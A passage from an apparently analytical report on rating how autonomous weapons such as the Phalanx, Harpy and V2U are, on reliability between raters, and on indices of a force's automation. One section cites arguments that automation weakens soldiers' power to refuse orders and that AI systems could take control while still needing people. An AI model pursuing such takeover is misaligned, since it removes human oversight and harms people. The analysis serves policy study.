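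The US category is harder to apply. With only its manual mode, the Phalanx would be semi-autonomous, but the directive's review rules classify the gun by its most autonomous mode. The table follows the same rule and gives one category for the whole weapon. To describe a particular engagement, a rater would need to know which mode the crew had chosen.

Rating most defensive systems by their usual mode would be misleading. A ship might keep its Phalanx in automatic for only 10 hours a year, about 0.1% of the time, but those could be the only hours in which anyone attacked the ship. The highest available mode is a better guide to what the gun might do in a war, although it gives a cautious navy's gun the same rating as a careless navy's. A survey could record the highest mode and the orders on when to use it, if the navy published them.

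A lower mode is not always much safer. In March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the crew, who had about a minute to decide, launched the interceptor. On that account, people were in the loop and the engagement was at level 5, but they acted on the system's mistaken identification. The deaths also show why Patriot meets the UN condition about loss of life, although many of its targets are missiles with nobody aboard.

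A Patriot crew can return to semi-automatic mode within moments, but nobody can add a modem to a V2U after launch. Removing the modem was therefore a permanent change for that drone, and anyone who recovered it could see the change. A survey that rated the V2U in July 2025 and was not updated would have been wrong by November about whether an operator could still intervene, even though the drone's name and most of its airframe had stayed the same.

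The V2U also has a reconnaissance version, which carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. It may use much of the same software to find objects. Because it has no weapon, it falls outside both the American and UN definitions, so the name "V2U" covers drones that belong in different columns as well as at different levels.

Outsiders can see neither a switch nor a missing part on the Altius. If a software setting accounts for the difference between how the drone is used and how it is marketed, a customer could move it from level 5 to level 6 without any visible change.

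### Which weapons the scales place alike

Only the Reaper rates near the bottom of every scale, if navigation is excluded. With the autopilot on, its navigation rates level 7, higher than anything the Phalanx or a Patriot battery does to get into position. The earlier Switchblades rate equally low, but a rater could class them as missiles and exclude them from ALFUS.

The Harpy and the V2U without a modem get the highest rating on nearly every scale that applies to them. The exception is the NATO ladder, which rates the Harpy 2 or 3, the same as a Phalanx whose crew can stop it from firing. That ladder is the worst of the five scales at distinguishing these weapons, because six of the eight could be rated level 3.

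The scales disagree most about the two defensive systems and the Altius. The Phalanx, which the US Navy has had since around 1980, does no navigation, but in automatic mode it is at the highest engagement level that still lets a person intervene. A newer drone such as the Altius is far better at flying, but in reported practice it is at a lower engagement level. Ranking the two by general sophistication would therefore give the wrong order for control over the shot.

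As reportedly used, the Altius is semi-autonomous under the American rule but falls within the UN characterisation. Both results follow from their definitions, so better evidence about the drone would not remove the conflict. Better evidence might remove it for the Kargu-2. Raters could use reliable logs from Libya to determine whether the munition selected its own targets there, and its software to determine whether it was capable of doing so, but they would still have to agree on which of those facts should decide the rating.

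These ratings have little to do with a weapon's age. The Harpy can do what it did in the early 1990s, yet it meets a definition that negotiators adopted in 2026 in talks on emerging technology. ARI argues that software is the important change since such weapons appeared. A trained model can give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions differ from its training data, and its operators may have no warning.

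The table has almost no way to record that change. The Harpy listens for radio signals within a preset range, while the V2U apparently looks for vehicles and people in camera images. After the May 2025 attack, Long War Journal suggested that the V2U might be unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or that its makers might have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets. A village contains many more things that could look like a military vehicle on camera than things that transmit like an air-defence radar. Yet apart from the NATO level, where the Harpy could be at 2 or 3, the later V2U has the same ratings as the Harpy.

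## Whether independent raters would agree

The ratings of the eight weapons come from a single reading of public sources. A second rater with the same sources might put the Phalanx at level 7, or decline to rate the V2U's target selection, and neither choice would be an obvious mistake. Researchers measure this kind of disagreement by having two or more people rate the same cases separately, then calculating how far they agree.

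### Agreement beyond chance

The share of cases on which two raters agree makes a scale look better than it is, because they would agree on some cases even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

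Suppose two raters sort 20 weapons into autonomous and not autonomous. Both say autonomous for 4 weapons and both say not autonomous for 10. They disagree about the other 6, and each of them calls 3 of those autonomous. The observed agreement is 14 / 20, or 0.70. Each rater has used "autonomous" for 7 weapons (35%) and "not autonomous" for 13 (65%). If they had handed out the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed with a probability of 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.545. Kappa is therefore:

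(0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.155 / 0.455 ≈ 0.34

The raters agreed on 70% of the weapons but achieved only about a third of the agreement available beyond chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything belongs in one category. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) placed 49 robots on a five-level scale and put 42 of them at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. A second rater who put all 49 at level 1 without reading anything would agree with 86% of those ratings, but kappa would be exactly 0. The article gives no agreement figure, and one researcher screened all the records. A survey of weapons could easily have the same problem if most of the weapons left target selection to a person.

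Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. Weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement more when the ratings are further apart, and compares the average penalty with the average expected by chance. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous systems in healthcare, uses weighted kappa for ordered levels because a disagreement between adjacent levels is less serious than one that spans several.

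That reasoning doesn't transfer well to the Sheridan–Verplank scale. With the usual quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the number of levels between the two ratings. Two raters who put a gun at levels 5 and 6 get a penalty of only 1, although they disagree about whether it will fire if the operator does nothing. The penalty rises to 9 if they choose levels 7 and 10, even though they then agree that nobody can stop the shot. The weights bring back the assumption of equal steps, which an ordinal scale doesn't support. It would be better to group the levels into in, on and out of the loop before calculating agreement, or to choose the penalties by hand and publish them.

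Cohen's kappa compares only two raters at a time. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 also means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, suggested requiring at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

### The missing study

Nobody appears to have published a study in which several people independently rated a set of fielded weapons on an autonomy scale. The Pentagon was placing aircraft on such a scale by 2005, and Roff and SIPRI later coded hundreds of weapons, but it is unknown how often a second coder would have agreed with their judgments. Conn describes Roff coding the 284 weapons personally and mentions no second coder. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), there is still no universally accepted standard for determining objectively whether a machine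 is a fully autonomous weapon.

The nearest substitute for a direct test is Aiken (2021), *Classifying AI Systems*, in which 361 people gave 1,831 ratings of AI systems. The only weapon among those systems was the Aegis missile-defence system. The participants were Americans from an online marketplace for small tasks, and only 13% said they were highly familiar with AI. Each read a one-paragraph description of a system and rated it with one of four frameworks. Participants rated the system's autonomy and impact under all four frameworks, and seven other characteristics under the longest.

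Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of participants chose the same level. With the best of the three short frameworks, participants rated impact consistently for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two.

Aiken also calculated the share of all pairs of participants who agreed, a stricter measure. If seven people out of ten choose "high" and three choose "medium", only 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 53%. In the experiment, pairwise agreement ranged from 94% for the impact of Aegis to 28% for the autonomy of two other systems, one that searches for people and boats in distress and one that scores the quality of face images. The 28% figure came from a framework with four autonomy levels, so pairs choosing at random would have agreed 25% of the time.

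Aegis was one of the easier systems to rate. With each short framework, at least 65% of participants gave it the same autonomy level as Aiken's experts. But participants read a description in which the system detects missiles and fires interceptors at them, with no mention of a crew or operating modes. Raters who knew that Aegis has different modes would have found it harder to choose a level. So although the result is good evidence that people can extract a level from a clear paragraph, it only weakly supports the claim that they would agree about a real ship.

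The autonomy rating of Aegis fell below the 65% threshold with the longest framework, even though that framework used the same level names as one of the short ones. Aiken also found that systems with consistent autonomy ratings tended to be at the top of the scale. If the same is true of weapons, raters would agree more readily about the Harpy than about the Altius, and would disagree mostly about weapons that share the work with a person.

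The wording of the levels probably matters. Participants did better with levels named for what the system does without a person ("action", "decision" and "perception") than with "high", "medium" and "low". The framework with the descriptive names also had shorter definitions and no level for "no autonomy", so the names may not explain the whole improvement. In a cleaner comparison, participants who could consult a summary table of the levels gave more consistent and accurate ratings than those who used the same framework without one.

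Expertise may not help much. Eleven US government employees also took part, and their autonomy ratings were consistent in only 29% of cases, compared with 57% for their impact ratings. That group is too small for a firm conclusion. The experts who supplied the reference answers also disagreed with one another about some systems.

Even for a single experiment, the conclusion depends on the threshold. OECD (2021) working notes on early results from 38 participants using the longest framework list autonomy among the characteristics classified well, because the majority was right about all but two systems. In that framework, no system's autonomy rating was both consistent and correct in the final analysis, which included more participants and used the 65% threshold.

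Two studies on other subjects suggest that raters agree more when they have everything they need in front of them than when they must judge what a technology can do. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) used fixed rules to sort software developers' survey answers by how much autonomy they would accept from AI. Two researchers, one of whom had no part in devising the rules, separately coded 67 sets of answers and reached a weighted kappa of 0.94. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts judged how far current AI could automate various work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks needed. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.539 for the first question and 0.511 for the second. Weapons raters with a good manual may therefore agree on how to rate a system as its brochure describes it, but agree less on whether the brochure is true.

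A high reliability figure can also measure something other than agreement between raters. *Toward RAPS* (2024), which presents a questionnaire about how autonomous a robot seems, reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.928. That figure means that answers to the different questions tend to be correlated, but it doesn't show that different people gave the same robot the same score.

### How published sources classify the same weapon

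Governments, manufacturers and researchers have all classified some of the same weapons. Their categories and samples differ too much for a meaningful kappa, but their disagreements indicate that independent raters would also disagree.

The Phalanx is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but Wyatt points out in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that it does not fit China's 2018 description, which required a weapon to be impossible to terminate once active. That description also required a weapon to learn from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations, which rules out the Harpy. A British definition from 2011 required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction".

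On the public evidence, none of the eight weapons meets either the Chinese or the British definition. Two raters applying either definition would therefore each answer "no" eight times. Their observed agreement and chance agreement would both be 1, so kappa would be undefined (0 divided by 0). A definition that excludes every existing weapon is also useless for a survey.

The sources on the Kargu-2 disagree about events as well as definitions. *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here*, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against such weapons, lists the Kargu-2 as an autonomous weapon based on the UN report on Libya. The manufacturer disputes that reading. Bode and Watts say that loitering munitions advertised with a person in the loop "cannot neatly be classified" as autonomous weapons.

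Raters could disagree even about the Harpy, which most raters would put at the top of a scale. Its maker advertises it as fully autonomous, but Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode. A rater coding the weapon's capability could ignore that doubt, while one coding its use would have to enter "unknown".

### What a better manual could fix

*Vague boundaries* are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. Roff complained that the word "select" in the Pentagon's definition might mean "detect", in which case a radar that notices an aircraft would have selected it. A coding manual can rule out that reading in a sentence. It can also set a minimum time for a veto, such as five seconds, so that raters using the same figures for the missile would give the Phalanx the same level. The cutoff would still be somewhat arbitrary, and even perfect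 agreement on it would not show that a sailor with six seconds could really intervene.

Raters also need a rule for what counts as one weapon. The OECD notes raise the questions of how a rater can know where a system starts and ends, and whether two similar systems from different developers count as one. Patriot's navigation rating depends on whether the rater treats the battery or the missile as the weapon.

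*Different senses of the rating* can also be fixed, at least in principle. Lee and colleagues rated each surgical robot by its highest capability, a clear rule that another team could follow. A weapons manual could have separate columns for capability, configuration, authorisation and use, so that one rater wouldn't code the Altius from its brochure while another coded it from an interview with its chief executive. But raters may have to enter "unknown" in some of those columns, because forces rarely publish their settings or rules of engagement.

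Conn and colleagues point out that a weapon's components depend on one another in ways that make it hard to tell when their combined effect turns a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. No wording is likely to remove this difficulty, which is a good reason to avoid asking raters for an overall verdict.

*Makers' claims* are harder to deal with because the facts are often hidden. Lee and colleagues found three surgical robots whose makers advertised machine-learning features that did not appear in the summaries they had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They could find this discrepancy because the FDA publishes the summaries, but there is no public equivalent for weapons. Watts and Bode warn that open sources on loitering munitions can be vague and even contradictory, and that they had neither used the weapons nor seen them tested.

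A manual can specify how much weight raters should give a brochure. That would make their ratings more alike without making them more accurate, and kappa can't detect an error that both raters share.

Software updates are the hardest cause of disagreement to fix, because outside raters seldom have a weapon's code. CRAB-H and similar schemes rely on the assessor being able to examine the system, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) scores AI agents by inspecting their code for signs of impact and human oversight. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) proposes rating a system by its visible behavior, but a drone that dives on a truck looks much the same whether the software or a person chose the truck.

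Hardware changes can be almost as hard to follow. According to Watts and Bode, the Harpy's maker developed a data link for it so that operators could designate targets remotely. A Harpy with that link could have a person in the loop, so only the version without it should get the top ratings. Most accounts call both versions "the Harpy". The FDA requires a new submission when a maker modifies a surgical robot, which creates a dated public record. Even so, Lee and colleagues grouped older models with their newest versions, and a rating for the newest may be too high for a robot that a hospital bought ten years ago. A manual can forbid such grouping and require a version number, but raters can't provide one if the manufacturer keeps it secret.

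### A usable protocol

A protocol for weapons would need six rules:

1. **Fix the unit.** The manual says whether raters are coding a munition, a launcher with its crew or a whole battery, and over what part of the mission.
2. **Date the version.** Each entry names a software version, or at least the date of the evidence. An update creates a new entry and leaves the old one in place.
3. **Rate each function separately.** Navigation, target selection and engagement each get a code of in, on or out of the loop, and the entry states whether that describes capability, configuration, authorisation or use.
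4. **Grade the evidence.** An A could mean that someone has inspected the weapon or its records, a B that independent sources agree, and a C that the rating depends on inference or an interested party's claim.
5. **Allow "unknown".** Raters use it when the evidence is too weak, and never as a middle level.
6. **Use two blind raters.** Neither sees the other's codes until both have finished, and at least one had no part in writing the manual.

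The evidence grade has to stay separate from the autonomy rating. Otherwise, a poorly documented weapon might get a lower rating just because little is known about it. *CRAB-H* keeps the two separate by distinguishing what a system can do from the reasons to trust the assessment.

Both raters should first work from the same sources, so that any disagreement comes from how they read the manual or weigh the evidence. For some weapons, each rater should also search for sources independently. Finding the evidence is a large part of the work, so a survey that skips these independent searches will look more reliable than it is.

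Counting shared "unknown" codes as agreement can inflate the agreement rate. Suppose two raters both enter "unknown" for the same 12 of 20 weapons and agree on 5 of the other 8. They agree on 85% of all entries, but on only 62.5% of the weapons they both rated. A survey should publish both figures.

Twenty weapons would also be too few. By a common approximation, the kappa of 0.34 in the earlier example has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.78, which is compatible with anything from chance to fairly good agreement. With 200 weapons and the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.20 to 0.48. The survey should report a separate figure for each function, because good agreement about navigation could hide poor agreement about target selection. *CRAB-H* removes a characteristic from certification if raters can't agree on it reliably, and handles it through operating requirements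 instead. A weapons survey could withhold any column on which raters didn't agree reliably and publish their reasons.

Here is how two careful raters might fill in the form for a V2U without a modem:

| Field | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One drone, from launch to impact | One drone, from launch to impact |
| Version | Recovered in November 2025, software version unknown | Recovered in November 2025, software version unknown |
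| Sense | Configuration at launch | Configuration at launch |
| Navigation | Out of the loop, A | Out of the loop, A |
| Target selection | Out of the loop, C | Unknown |
| Engagement | Out of the loop, A | Out of the loop, A |

These raters disagree over whether grade C evidence is enough to support a rating, though they agree about what "out of the loop" means and have read the same sources. Setting a minimum grade in the manual could settle this, but a strict minimum would leave many of the most disputed weapons without a rating for target selection, and a lenient one would fill the survey with manufacturers' and combatants' claims.

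## From ratings of single weapons to a measure of a whole force

Even if two raters agreed about every weapon in an army, someone would still have to combine their ratings to measure how far the whole army had moved towards full automation. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is one sign that people will want such a measure. Before choosing a formula for combining the ratings, they would have to define a fully automated force.

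### Weapons, strikes and cooperation

The phrase could mean that every weapon acts alone, that every strike happens without human approval, or that the force can fight without human cooperation.

Autonomy scales rate weapons, so they are best at showing whether weapons act alone. A force equipped only with Harpies would get the top level on nearly every scale, but it would still depend on crews to decide where and when to launch each munition. A force also isn't automated just because its soldiers stay away from the fighting. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone. No infantry took part, but as CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* points out, people were operating the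 machines by remote control.

Whether a human approves a strike depends on how the weapon is used, and the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe this directly. For example, an army whose only weapons are Patriot batteries that can fire by themselves could still have its crews order every launch. Raters can record that approval with the Sheridan–Verplank levels or the British PACT scale if they code each engagement rather than the battery. They can't record it with the NATO industrial group's ladder, because that ladder mostly classifies the software.

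Cooperation matters most to researchers who worry that governments or AI systems could stop needing people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. The government can't antagonise them too much, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. How much it weakens them depends on how many people a force still needs and how easily it could replace those who refuse, and none of the autonomy scales records either.

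Suppose one force has 10,000 drones that load, launch and repair themselves, and a single officer who approves every strike. A person is in the loop for every attack, but the force's leader needs only that officer to obey. A second force has 10,000 Harpies and 2,000 soldiers who transport and launch them. Nobody approves the individual targets, but the force can't fight if the soldiers refuse. The second force is more automated if the measure is whether a person approves each strike, but the first is more automated if the measure is how many people must cooperate for the force to fight.

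In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring an industry's automation by how much its output would fall if all the people left, a test that would suit the cooperation question. An industry reaches "adequacy" when the machines can produce anything by themselves, "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. Despite its machinery, farming has not reached adequacy, because nothing would grow if nobody worked.

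For an armed force, the loss from removing people would depend heavily on the period. It could be small over an hour and almost total over a month. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, for example, might defend its area for an hour without a crew, but nobody would refill the launchers.

Complete independence from people may also come too late to serve as a warning. In an earlier Planned Obsolescence article, Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still needing people for important physical tasks. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she suggests weaker milestones, such as how many people the machines still need and whether those people must be experts.

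Drones are already reducing the need for expertise. The 2025 CSIS study found that soldiers could learn to operate unmanned systems with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. An operator with a rare skill can obstruct a government by refusing to work, but one whose job takes an afternoon to learn is much easier to replace.

### Why the levels cannot be averaged

Suppose Force A has 90 weapons at level 2 of a ten-level scale and 10 at level 10. Force B has 100 weapons, all at level 3. Their averages are:

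Force A: (90 × 2 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 2.8

Force B: (100 × 3) / 100 = 3.0

Force B seems slightly more automated. But the levels are ordinal, so relabelling level 10 as 20 is equally legitimate, and it changes Force A's average:

(90 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 3.8

Force A now ranks higher, although no weapon in either force has changed. The ranking reverses when the label for the top level exceeds 12.

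The original ranking is hard to defend on the 2000 version of the Sheridan–Verplank scale. At level 3 the computer only narrows the options, so a person chooses every target that Force B attacks, whereas Force A has ten weapons that nobody can stop. Force B still gets the higher average because raising 100 weapons one level, from 2 to 3, adds 100 points, while raising ten weapons eight levels adds only 80.

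The median, or middle rating, stays at the same level under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. It is level 2 for Force A and level 3 for Force B. But Force A's median would still be level 2 if 49 of its weapons were at level 10, so the median is a poor way to detect a minority of dangerous weapons.

Whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, one force is more automated than another if its share of weapons at or above each level is never smaller, and is larger for at least one level. Forces A and B cannot be ranked this way. Force B has the larger share of weapons at level 3 or higher (100%, compared with 10% for Force A), but Force A has the larger share at level 4 or higher (10%, compared with none for Force B).

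If Force A moved ten more weapons from level 2 to level 10, it would pass the test when compared with its earlier state. A survey may therefore show that a force has become more automated even when it can't rank that force against another. The test still counts a missile battery and a small drone as one weapon each, which may not be the weighting anyone wants.

### Indices that avoid averaging levels

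Several other measures are possible, and they need very different data:

| Index | What it is closest to measuring | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weapons above a stated line | Whether weapons act alone | An inventory by version, with a rating for each version |
| Share of strikes without human approval | Whether people approve strikes | A log of every strike, with who chose the target and who could stop the attack |
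| Least automated function | Whether the force needs human cooperation | A list of every essential task and who performs it |
| People needed per strike | How much human cooperation the force needs | Crew records and a count of strikes over the same period |

#### Share of weapons

Ukraine's drones illustrate the share of weapons above a set level of autonomy. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, according to the 2025 CSIS study, and built nearly 2 million drones that year. AI-enhanced drones were therefore about 0.5% of the total. Breaking Defense (2025) describes the 10,000 as those that definitely used AI guidance, so the share could have been higher.

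The threshold in this example is AI guidance, which helped a drone through the last 100 to 1,000 metres of its flight. Setting the threshold at choosing targets without a person would have given a much smaller share. The CSIS study found that even drones that could operate without direct human control typically didn't find, select and engage targets by themselves.

#### Share of strikes

Ukraine also collects some of the data for an index based on strikes. Its Ministry of Defence awards units points for each confirmed hit, which they exchange for drones and other equipment. The ministry's *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* reports 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025. The ministry recorded more than 800,000 in roughly the first half of 2026, according to *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026).

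The published totals show the types of target but not how autonomous the drones were. However, the ministry has an award for hits by fibre-optic drones, which suggests its records can distinguish at least one method of control. It could add a field for whether a person or the drone selected the target, though its videos of hits would rarely confirm that entry.

The result would also depend on whether the ministry counted hits or launches. The 2025 CSIS study found that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Suppose a unit launches 900 hand-flown drones with a 15% success rate and 100 AI-guided ones with a 75% success rate. The hand-flown drones would score 135 hits and the AI-guided ones 75, so the AI-guided drones would make up 10% of the launches and 36% of the hits.

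Published figures on drones' share of strikes measure how much drones are used, though they are easily mistaken for a measure of autonomy. They would be the same if a pilot had flown every drone by hand and chosen every target. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande (CSIS, 2026) estimate that drones conduct roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war. The Ukrainian ministry put drones' share of targets hit at more than 90% in June 2026. In September, Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov had put their share of battlefield strikes at over 95%. The three figures have somewhat different denominators, so they don't form a clean trend.

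Even an accurate count of human-approved strikes could give false reassurance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, warns that a human in the loop could be reduced to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". An army where this happened could still truthfully report that people approved all its strikes. Logging how long each approval took and how many proposals operators rejected would help reveal this, although a low rejection rate could also mean that the software's proposals were good.

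An army at peace has no strikes to count, so this index is undefined for most of the world's armed forces most of the time. Exercises could provide some data if the rules for approving attacks in training matched those in war.

#### The least automated function

The index based on the least automated function rates a force by the essential task that still depends most on people. It uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering them in the same order doesn't change how forces rank. It is also useful for asking whether a force needs its soldiers' cooperation, because if its drones can't be loaded without them, they can stop the force by refusing.

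It is much worse at tracking gradual change. A force that had automated everything except loading would get the same rating as one that had automated nothing, then move straight to the top rating once it automated loading. The list of essential tasks would have to go well beyond navigation, target selection and engagement, and an outsider could rarely compile it.

#### People per strike

A count of people has a true zero, so an analyst can average and divide it. Bondar and Mande estimate that a typical strike by one FPV drone involves three to six people: a pilot for each drone in the group, an operator watching sensor and electronic warfare data, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander deciding whether to attack. If software let a crew of four carry out 20 strikes in the time one strike used to take, the figure would fall from 4 to 0.2 people per strike.

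But the number can also fall even when people still make all the same decisions. According to the 2025 CSIS study, a drone with autonomous navigation often needs only one or two attempts to hit a target that would otherwise take eight or nine drones. Crews would then spend far less time on each successful strike, even if they still chose every target. The count also leaves out the people who make, repair and deliver the drones, who can also refuse to cooperate.

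### Software that directs other weapons

Ukraine particularly needs orchestration software because it fields about 400 types of drones and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Its Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. It now also helps crews keep their drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe and analyse live video with AI. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

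Bondar and Mande argue that target selection can happen in the software that commands a munition. Because the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, they want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

They expect orchestration software to do this soon without an operator in the loop, so part of their case is a forecast. The 2025 CSIS study, which Bondar also wrote, found that people in Ukraine still made the decisions to engage.

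If the forecast is right, a force could automate its attacks without changing the rating of a single weapon. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each of which flies to whatever coordinates it receives and dives on them:

| Year | How the drones get their targets | Strikes without prior approval | Target selection by the drone itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An officer finds targets on video and sends the coordinates | 0% | None |
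| 2 | Software proposes targets and an officer approves each one | 0% | None |
| 3 | Software sends the coordinates unless an officer objects within ten seconds | 100% | None |
| 4 | Software sends the coordinates immediately | 100% | None |

The drones receive the same kind of message every year. An inspector who took one apart in year 1 and another in year 4 would find identical machines and give them the same rating, although by year 4 no person is choosing whom to attack.

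The share of autonomous weapons in year 4 depends on how the rater counts the software. The share is zero if the rater leaves the software out, 1 in 1,001 (about 0.1%) if the rater counts it as one extra weapon, and 100% if the rater treats each drone and the software as a single system.

The year 4 drones don't fit either American category, because no person selects their targets and the drones can't select targets themselves. The UN characterisation may fit them better, since it covers a weapon and other technology "operating together".

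#### The case for leaving the software out

Horowitz and Kahn argue in their CFR article that software that recommends targets is not a weapon system, because people decide whether to proceed and pass the targets to the weapons' operators. Under SIPRI's reading of an earlier Geneva draft, such software is not a weapon system either.

This boundary also keeps the category from becoming too broad. Bondar and Mande write that their approach would include any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That wording could cover a program that schedules ammunition deliveries, although their own definition requires selecting and engaging targets.

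The objection works well for year 2 of the example, when an officer decides on every proposal, but not for year 4, because no person then comes between the software's choice and the attack. Horowitz and Kahn describe how some militaries use recommendation software now, while Bondar and Mande are mainly concerned with what comes next. Bondar and Mande say that even America's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, was built for intelligence and targeting, and they don't think it can yet direct thousands of drones in real time.

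A survey could avoid disputes over the word "weapon" by rating the connection between the software and each type of drone. In the example, the drones' entry would change from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in year 3 and to "out of the loop" in year 4.

Compiling those entries would take a lot of work, especially for the United States. Bondar and Mande complain that each service is building its own version of the software and that drone makers supply separate programs for their own products. A single drone might get its targets from different programs on different days, with different rules for approval.

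### Comparisons over time

Measuring a trend requires using the same definitions each year. Trump's June 2026 memorandum makes this harder for the American categories, because it requires the Pentagon to review its directive annually after the first update. Suppose a survey finds 12 autonomous weapons in 2026 under the old definition and 33 in 2027 under a new one. If the new definition would have covered 30 weapons in 2026, the real increase was three. The surveyors would have to rate at least one year's weapons under both definitions to know this.

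Ukraine has the opposite problem. The 2025 CSIS study found that it had no formal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon. Its forces often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned", so a count of autonomous weapons based on their reports could rise with every purchase of hand-flown drones.

Old automatic weapons create a different difficulty because they can make the starting share of autonomous weapons very high. Suppose a navy has 100 weapons in 1990, and half are autonomous because they are guns that can fire at missiles by themselves. If it later buys 900 hand-flown attack drones, the share falls to 5%, and the navy seems to have become much less automated. If new software then lets 40 of the drones select their own targets, the share rises only to 9%. That is far below the 1990 figure, although the navy had no such drones then.

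Separate figures for defensive guns and attack drones would show this change, as would publishing the number of weapons alongside the share. Landmines also need their own category, because if a country has a million of them, almost any other weapon could be a negligible share of the total.

Software changes can make even a careful count obsolete within months. In September 2025 UNITED24 Media reported that the Vyriy-10, one of the most widely used drones at the front, would come with an AI guidance module as standard. The drone kept its name but could now finish an attack under heavy jamming. According to Trench Art, AI targeting spread to short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The 0.5% figure for 2024 is therefore far out of date.

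RBC-Ukraine reports that the module costs $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the cost of a typical FPV drone. It has a manual mode, an AI targeting mode and another AI mode for armoured targets. A drone inventory would have to record whether each drone had the module, and a strike log would have to record which mode the crew used.

Use can also lag well behind capability. In *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that both sides could already carry out independent attacks but weren't doing so widely. He expected adoption to increase within 18 months. Over that period, an index of capability might hardly change while an index of strikes rose quickly.

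News reports of individual attacks can't fill the gap unless they specify which function was autonomous. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026. She adds that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. "Autonomous guidance" could refer to either ability, so an analyst wouldn't know whether to count the attack under navigation or target selection.

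The trend may also reverse, because AI guidance is not the only way to deal with jamming. A fibre-optic drone trails a cable that carries the operator's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones have risen from about a fifth to 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard. The pilot can keep control until impact, in conditions where a radio-controlled drone would need software to finish the attack. A force that switched from AI-guided drones to fibre-optic ones could therefore carry out more of its strikes with drones while giving people more control over each strike.
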